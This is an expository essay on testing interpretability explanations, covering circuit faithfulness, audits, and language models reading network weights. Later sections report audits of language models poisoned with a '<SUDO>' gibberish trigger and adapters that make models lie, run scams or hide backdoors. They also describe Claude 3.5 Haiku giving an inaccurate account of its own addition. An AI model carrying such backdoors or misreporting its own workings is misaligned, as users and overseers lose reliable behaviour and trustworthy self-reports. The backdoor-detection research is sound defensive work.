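These examples show that the circuit doesn't match the model on every prompt of this kind, but not how often it fails. Each failure also depends on the altered prompt that supplied the activations outside the circuit. With another altered prompt, the circuit might have given the right answer. However, both pairs of prompts were matched as in the original dataset, so the failures occurred under ordinary test conditions.

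### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

New prompts test an explanation best when the explanation makes a surprising prediction about them. For example, the three-step IOI algorithm eliminates both names when each occurs twice, so it gives no answer. GPT-2 small usually still prefers the correct name on such prompts, but Wang and colleagues' test did not show whether the model was using the same circuit.

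In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts that also repeat the indirect object, and it still worked. They found that the model reused all of the circuit's components and mechanisms and only added some input connections. They named the mechanism behind this "S2 hacking", after the second mention of the subject.

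The published wiring suggests how this could happen. The circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads act at the second "John", so they can mark "John" as repeated without marking "Mary". The three-step summary therefore fails the test, while the more detailed account of the heads does much better. Lan and colleagues cite this study as a warning that circuits can change with the prompt format, but its main finding was how much stayed the same. The study is also a reason for caution about faithfulness scores, since a circuit can work well on prompts where the algorithm attributed to it would not.

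In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as balancing parentheses and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations by grouping similar activations or keeping only a few dimensions. The simplified models closely matched the originals on data like the training data, but less closely on new kinds of input. In some cases the simplified model failed on new inputs that the original handled, and in others it did better than the original, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the original.

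### Rival explanations, advance predictions and replication

Testing an explanation on new inputs helps only if a rival explanation would predict something different. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, two hidden units, A and B, copy the same yes-or-no input, and the network outputs "yes" if either unit does. With the other unit fixed at "no", a circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only B. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't help choose between them, because they are the same size.

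Naming the rival explanations helps the researcher see which experiment to run. If the researcher sets A to "yes" when the input is "no", the network outputs "yes", but the circuit containing only B predicts "no". Setting B to "yes" rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units passes every test. This example is easy because we know which units to change, but in a large network we may not know the redundant paths. An explanation may need revision if the study did not consider the right rival, as happened with the group-multiplication explanations.

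Preregistration means writing down the prediction and the analysis before running the test, which prevents researchers from adjusting either one afterwards. Psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Huang committed in advance to a single larger repeat, in which the chosen heads' extra effect on copying, compared with arithmetic, fell from 0.139 to 0.056. Without that commitment, Huang might have been tempted to keep repeating the test. Even if there is no real effect, at least one of five independent repeats will give a p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

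Registering claims in advance makes He et al.'s high success rate more impressive, but it doesn't rule out a rival explanation that makes the same predictions.

Huang reran the same code and got identical results, which shows that the published numbers match the code. But rerunning code also reproduces any mistakes in it, such as the faulty ablation that Huang found in an existing program. Replication is more informative when an independent researcher writes new code, uses new prompts or studies another model. Variengien retested the IOI circuit with a different method, but he had worked on the original study, so his retest was not fully independent.

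Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. They cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across model sizes and stages of training. A replication therefore has to specify what should stay the same. For example, the results from He and colleagues for re-seeded models refute a claim that the same heads carry the IOI answer in every model, but not a claim that every model uses the same kind of signal.

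### Auditing a circuit claim

Results like Variengien's, which he reported in a comment below a blog post, are easy to miss. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers could attach replications, negative results and criticisms to a published claim at any time. Users would debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulated. The platform would also record which claims depend on which experiments, and if an experiment turned out to be wrong, it would warn followers of the claims that relied on it.

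The proposal lists steps for auditing patching experiments. An auditor first collects the model version, code, prompts and random seeds. The auditor then checks that the altered prompts are realistic and change the model's behaviour, that the metric fits the hypothesis, and that the patched parts match the causal claim. After reproducing some of the results, the auditor varies the metric, prompts and seeds. In the invented medical study, the experiment passes the earlier checks but fails when the auditor changes the metric from the probability of "urgent" to the logit difference.

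Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation provides clear evidence on ten points. They tried it on a toy explanation of an IOI circuit.

| Point on the checklist | What it asks | Toy IOI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim of a minimal circuit | Does the explanation claim that the circuit is minimal or sparse? | yes |
| Sufficiency | Can the circuit produce the behaviour by itself? | yes |
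| Necessity | Does the behaviour suffer without it? | yes |
| Sparsity | Is the circuit small? | yes |
| Robustness | Does the result hold on new or different data? | yes |
| No cherry-picking | Is there evidence beyond favourable examples? | yes |
| Causal validation | Did the researchers use patching or ablation? | yes |
| Sanity checks | Did they compare the result with a null baseline? | yes |
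| Several seeds | Does the result hold for other random starts? | no |
| Ties in pruning | Did they explore equally good choices of what to remove? | no |

The last point matters because several connections are often equally good candidates for removal during a search. Removing a different one can lead to a different circuit, which may help explain why repeated searches in Makou and colleagues' study found circuits with so little overlap.

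The tool assesses only the written explanation, without rerunning any experiments. An explanation could get a "yes" for causal validation even if the interventions used can't distinguish it from a rival. The coset explanation of group multiplication might well have done so. Elsewhere, Lan and colleagues recommend testing rival explanations, but none of the ten points covers them. They also warn against treating a checklist as proof of quality, and say the platform does not yet have the active users it needs. Their two examples show how an audit would work but don't measure how often it would catch a false explanation.

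### The cost to exploratory work

Lan and colleagues consider the objection that the field is too young for standards and that standards might discourage unusual ideas. They reply that the requirements should be minimal and open to revision, and that starting early would expose disagreements while they are still manageable. This leaves open when a researcher should apply the controls.

When researchers are still looking for ideas, it would be a mistake to demand a full set of controls for each one. ARC's example of a circuit with eight inputs shows that part of a correct explanation can look almost worthless until someone finds the rest. A strict test at that stage could make a researcher abandon a good idea. Méloux and colleagues say that their framework is not for exploratory work.

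Researchers need these controls when they claim that an explanation is true, and some of the controls take very little computation. Huang had already measured the effect of each head, so the random comparisons needed no further runs, and the entire analysis took under four minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. Méloux and colleagues note that some randomised comparisons require only one extra run of the network.

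Other controls take longer. Repeating an automated circuit search on 20 randomised networks would take roughly 20 times as long as the original search. Some scores also make no sense for a randomised network. Heap and colleagues could not use a common measure of how much of a model's performance an autoencoder preserves, because a randomised model performs very badly. For a large model, a researcher could first test the explanation on new prompts and compare the circuit with random circuits from the same layers, then run the slower controls only if the explanation passes both tests.

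## Explanations written by language models

Researchers increasingly use language models for the repetitive work of testing explanations, and the models now write explanations too. Some models describe how they reached their own answers. Others run experiments on a second network, or read its weights as text, and report what it does. These explanations need the same checks as human ones, plus a check for whether the model is describing the network in question or repeating what it has read about similar networks.

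### A model's account of its own addition

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other determines that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. An estimate in the low nineties and a final 5 together give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

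Carrying digits is a correct way to add, so this account predicts the right answer to every sum, and researchers could discover that it was wrong only by looking inside the model. The mismatch is not very surprising, because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and nothing in that training required the explanation to match the model's own method.

The tracing is incomplete, though. It replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute and adds correction terms where the substitute gets the activations wrong. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. Anthropic reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The trace is good evidence that the two paths exist, but weaker evidence that the model does nothing else. The last-digit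 path does resemble the circles with a period of 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models.

A newer approach is to train models to describe themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models using the results of standard interpretability methods, including patching, as the correct answers. The models generally explained their own computations better than other models explained them, which suggests that they can make some use of their access to their own internals. However, a model trained this way learns to predict the interpretability method's results, so if patching supports a false explanation, the model learns to give it too.

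### Agents that investigate circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines a language-model agent that designs experiments on a circuit and revises its account of what each component does. The agent looked competitive when its explanation was compared with the one human experts published. But the underlying model may have read the experts' paper or guessed a component's role from what such components usually do. GPT-5's account of the IOI circuit was fluent but got the wiring wrong.

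Researchers can rule out recall of a published circuit by training new networks. In the unreviewed preprint *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small transformers, one each on Python code, Japanese written in Roman letters, and English. Each had four layers of six attention heads. Kundu removed the matrices that connect each network to its characters and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find the copying heads, the previous-token heads and the training language from the remaining weights. Claude could do calculations on the weights in Python but was not allowed to run the network.

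Kundu found the right answers by running the complete models on repeated random characters. Each model had one clear copying head, a different one in each. Opus 5.5 included the right head in all 15 runs, five for each model, but it often named other heads as well. For the Python model it named the same four heads every time, and a random choice of four out of 24 would include the right one only a sixth of the time.

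Opus 5.5 could not have remembered these answers, but it did remember a method from the literature. Without any hint in the prompt, it multiplied out the QK and OV matrices and measured how strongly the heads compose, much as Elhage and colleagues had done. Its familiarity with the literature also misled it into concluding that previous-token heads must be in the first layer, so it never found the Python model's strongest one, which is in the third.

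In another experiment, Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma models, each with 270 million parameters. One model in each pair learned to answer correctly, and the other learned to give whatever answer the user suggested. Opus 5.5, given only the weights, correctly identified the model that followed the user's suggestions in all six runs. It also named an attention head that it said was responsible for the difference. None of those heads passed a test Kundu had set in advance, which required the head to pay much more attention to the user's suggestion in one model than in the other. When Opus 5.5 could also look at attention patterns, it named different heads, and all six of its answers passed.

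The first set of heads may still be right. Opus 5.5 had claimed that those heads copy the answer more strongly once they attend to it, which an attention test can't measure, and Kundu did not ablate them. The six correct identifications also came from only three pairs of models, and both runs on each pair identified the same head, so they are closer to three independent results.

### Reading weights as text

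Kundu was replicating a blog post from November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT. They gave small networks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as rows of numbers. According to Kundu's summary, Astra named the game each of four networks played and the shape each of three image generators drew, all without tools. It also repaired the controller of a simulated car by changing 3.5% of its weights, and wrote new networks that play simple video games and Go. Takehi and colleagues call this *weight-space programming*.

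Most of these results came from one to four attempts, and the post did not include grading rules. One critic, Matthew Honnibal, pointed out that only three experiments used raw weights alone, and that every experiment on a language model also used Python. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra probably developed the ability because its training included earlier experiments of this kind by people.

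The follow-up studies appeared within the same month, without peer review, and language models wrote much of their code. The simplest reading results replicated. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a working note from a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute, gave the four game-playing networks to Astra and Opus 5.5. Each model named the right game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

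However, the game networks are unusually easy to read. Their input is a 10 × 10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt says which channel is which. The gradient for a first-layer weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ji}}=\delta_j\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input and $\delta_j$ is the error signal at hidden unit $j$. If an object never appears in a certain square, $x_i$ is always zero and the weight stays near its small initial value. The large first-layer weights therefore form a map of where things appeared during training. Goworek and colleagues plotted these maps, and a person can see Breakout's paddle along the bottom row.

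The researchers then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment, and Astra recovered the layout in every run. For Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. The player must also choose "no action" while standing there. In a game the researchers designed, "up" and "down" fire shots, which Astra identified in only one run of three. It never found that a missed shot wraps around the screen and can hit the player. Astra's descriptions were mostly right about where things are but wrong about how the game works, which is what a circuit explanation is supposed to provide.

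### Names supplied from memory

Image classifiers offer fewer clues, because their inputs are just colours and their outputs are numbered. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, another unreviewed preprint, Ahmed (2026) trained classifiers with about 125,000 weights and gave them to Opus 5.5 without tools or class names. Most conditions were run only once, and Claude Code assigned the scores without an independent second rater.

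Opus 5.5 was good at small calculations. Some layers of these networks keep a running variance, which starts at 1 and retains 90% of its old value at each training step. Values near $0.9^3=0.729$ suggest three steps, and the network in question had indeed stopped after three. Opus 5.5 also worked out that one network had probably learned from greyscale images, even though the prompt described them as colour. If the three colour channels are identical, they receive identical gradients, so the differences between their weights never change. The weights start between $-1/\sqrt{27}$ and $1/\sqrt{27}$, so no two channels can ever differ by more than

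$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{27}}\approx0.385.$$

The largest differences in the two greyscale networks were 0.367 and 0.345. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because two networks trained on colour photographs of food were also below the limit, at 0.383 and 0.382.

The most revealing test used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing what the network had learned. Opus 5.5 correctly grouped those four outputs together, but then concluded that the groups matched the standard order. It labelled output 4 a deer and output 7 a horse, when they were an automobile and a truck. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. This was one run, so we don't know how often such errors would occur.

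Opus 5.5 noticed that the outputs it took for "cat" and "dog" seemed to oppose each other, which would be odd for two similar animals. It listed this as evidence against CIFAR-10 but never considered that someone might have reordered the labels. In a separate run, it mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. One feature responded to green and favoured output 4. That output stood for trees, but Opus 5.5 called it "frog".

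Kundu's results on the training language follow the same pattern. Opus 5.5 answered "English" in all 15 runs, so its five correct answers on the English model are not evidence that it could identify the language. It had made a useful estimate of how many different characters each model used, which was much higher for Python than for the other two. But it interpreted every estimate as a sign of English and never considered romanised Japanese, though its stated confidence was only 30–40%. Since Kundu had removed the matrices that identify the characters, "unclear" might have been the best answer.

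Another of Kundu's experiments shows that a model can easily misread contrary evidence as support for its default answer. Kundu padded the controllers for four standard tasks so that they all had eight inputs and four outputs, which happens to be the shape of the lunar-landing task. Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In the network that balances a pole, the padding had made the outputs match in pairs. Opus 5.5 noticed this every time and mistook the pairs for the lander's side engines. Kundu then padded the networks to a different shape. As with human researchers, it mattered whether the model had thought of the right alternative. Opus 5.5 was right in all seven responses that mentioned padding or unused inputs, and wrong in all 21 that did not.

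### What the controls isolate

| Control | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights within each matrix | Does the answer depend on where the weights are? | Astra and Opus 5.5 fell to chance on games, but Opus 5.5 still guessed CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence, in one run |
| Use an untrained network | Will the reader describe a task when the network has learned none? | Opus 5.5 recognised all 10 as untrained |
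| Reorder the outputs | Do the class names come from the network or from a remembered order? | all nine interpreted pairs wrong, in one run |
| Reorder the hidden units | Does the reading depend on the arbitrary order of the units? | Astra's reading hardly changed, in two very small networks |
| Use new games | Can the reader describe an unfamiliar task? | Astra found the layout but missed most of the rules |
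| Hide the weights and show only predictions | Do the weights add anything? | with a calculator, Astra did as well without them |

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, also an unreviewed preprint, ran the tests in the fourth and last rows. Reordering hidden units changes where every weight appears but not what the network computes. They also reversed the signs of half the units, which is harmless because

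$$v\tanh(w\cdot x+b)=(-v)\tanh(-w\cdot x-b).$$

The researchers had planted a relationship in each network. Astra estimated its strength at 2.35 before the change and 2.44 afterwards in one network, and at 1.72 and 1.71 in the other. Astra's formulas explained 96–97% of the variation in the changed networks' predictions. It was therefore not recognising a familiar arrangement of numbers, although these networks had only 105 weights each.

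Passing this control is only weak evidence that Astra had worked out the function. Kundu found a similar control close to trivial for Opus 5.5. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the total size of the weights leaving each input, so a reader who looked only at a first-layer map would also pass. The high accuracy of Astra's formulas is better evidence.

The label control has the opposite weakness, because it shows clearly when the reader fails but doesn't show why. Opus 5.5 may be unable to connect visual features to outputs, or it may not have tried once it recognised CIFAR-10. Ahmed points to the model's statements that it had looked closely at the first and last layers and only sampled the middle ones. He acknowledges that these are self-reports, and Haiku's story about carrying digits is a reason not to rely on them. A more direct test, which Ahmed proposes but did not run, would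 be to give the model one input and ask for the exact output.

### Calculation and network size

Liu and Yang also measured how Astra's reading changed with the size of the network. They trained networks on simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage to predict death within a month. Most of these networks contained a planted relationship, such as the risk rising only when a laboratory value is above 6. Astra had to write a simple formula that imitates the network.

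Liu and Yang scored the formula on whether it captured the planted relationship. For the threshold, they compared the effect of raising the laboratory value from 5 to 9 with that of raising it from 1 to 5. The planted rule adds 0.9 to the log-odds of death for each unit above 6, so the first effect is 2.7, the second is 0 and the difference is 2.7. Any straight line gives a difference of 0. A formula passed if its difference had the right sign and was at least half as large as the network's.

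| Weights in the network | No tools | Calculator and weights | Calculator and predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 2,817 (three hidden layers) | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

On the network with 3,457 weights, Astra without tools gave very different answers in repeated runs. In the failed runs, it wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out the network's slope for an average patient and extended it as a straight line. The slope was correct, but a straight line misses thresholds and interactions. When Astra had a calculator, no runs failed, and it made no difference whether it could see the weights.

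Liu and Yang conclude that computation matters more than access to the weights for auditing networks of this kind. This seems right for questions about what a network predicts. In another task, Astra found a group of patients whose risk the network underestimated in all three runs, both with and without access to the weights. But a circuit explanation describes how a network computes its predictions, and the predictions alone are not enough to establish that. Liu and Yang's scoring would accept the same formula for networks A and B, even though they add their numbers in a different order.

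Other researchers train models specifically to read weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt's workshop paper *Weight Oracles* (2026) fine-tunes a language model with 3 billion parameters to detect properties such as backdoors in small transformers. The model learns in stages and passes any operation that involves no weights to ordinary code. Ahmed notes that these models reach up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases when they simulate small transformers. This shows that a specialised model with computational help can read the weights, but not that a general-purpose model can do so unaided. Simulation also tests whether a model can reproduce the network's outputs, which it could do without being able to say which parts of the network do what.

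### Correct verdicts with wrong reasons

An auditor might accept a correct verdict without an explanation of the mechanism. Goworek and colleagues tested this by giving Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models, one of which had been poisoned to produce gibberish in response to the keyword "<SUDO>". Astra could read the files but not run code.

| What Astra had to find | Correct | Did it find the trigger or the behaviour? |
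|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | no |
| Model poisoned only at the end | 7 of 10 | no |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run scams | 23 of 32 | no |
| Adapter with a hidden backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two effort settings | no |

Someone guessing at random would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, and at least 23 out of 32 about 1% of the time. The 1% figure assumes 32 independent cases, but there were only two malicious adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour), so it probably overstates the evidence.

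Astra's explanation was wrong even when its score was perfect. It noticed that some rare tokens had changed in the poisoned model but not in the clean one, and mistook them for the trigger. The researchers think these tokens changed because they were part of the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra also usually said, wrongly, that the model poisoned at the end of training had learned to stop early.

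A successful repair can mislead in the same way. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra attributed the model's failures to a direction inside the network that made it repeat itself until it ran out of space, and removed that direction. Kundu gave the same model to Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to between 51.4% and 58.1% without touching that direction. Opus 5.5 changed the final layer's scale, which made the model's word choices more random, and adjusted the scores of particular tokens. Both repairs reduced the repetition, so we can't tell from the improvement alone whether Astra was right about the cause.

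Opus 5.5's repairs of simple controllers depended even less on the original mechanism. One controller always pushed a car to the right and never got it up a hill. Opus 5.5 correctly diagnosed this, and with each of its five edits the car reached the flag in at least 99.9% of episodes. But the edits overrode the trained units with a standard rule, which was to push in the direction the car is already moving. Such an edit shows that the model understands the task and can write a working rule into weights, but it gives little evidence of whether the model understood the original weights.

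### Networks written as programs

Language models can give much better explanations of networks they wrote themselves. Astra's Breakout network uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict where it will land. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5, separately, to translate this network into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both models' descriptions of the units matched the design Astra gave when it wrote the network.

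This is stronger evidence than most circuit studies by humans have, because the explanation covers every unit and agrees with a design written down in advance. This is possible because these networks are programs. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in transformers that another group, Singh and colleagues, wrote for language tasks. Across 21 of the 24 models they released, 99% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 95% of the rest are small integers or powers of two.

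Language models write much worse networks for tasks that no simple program can solve. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, Astra's classifiers for handwritten digits were right about 50% of the time. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit is right 82% of the time, and a trained network of the same size is right about 97% of the time. The benchmark *WeightBench* (2026) likewise finds that language models can write working control networks but lack the precision to fix a large model without serious damage elsewhere.

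Written networks could still be useful for testing interpretability methods, because whoever writes one can state in advance what each unit does. They would be more varied than the networks Tracr compiles, but share the drawback of having much tidier weights than trained networks.
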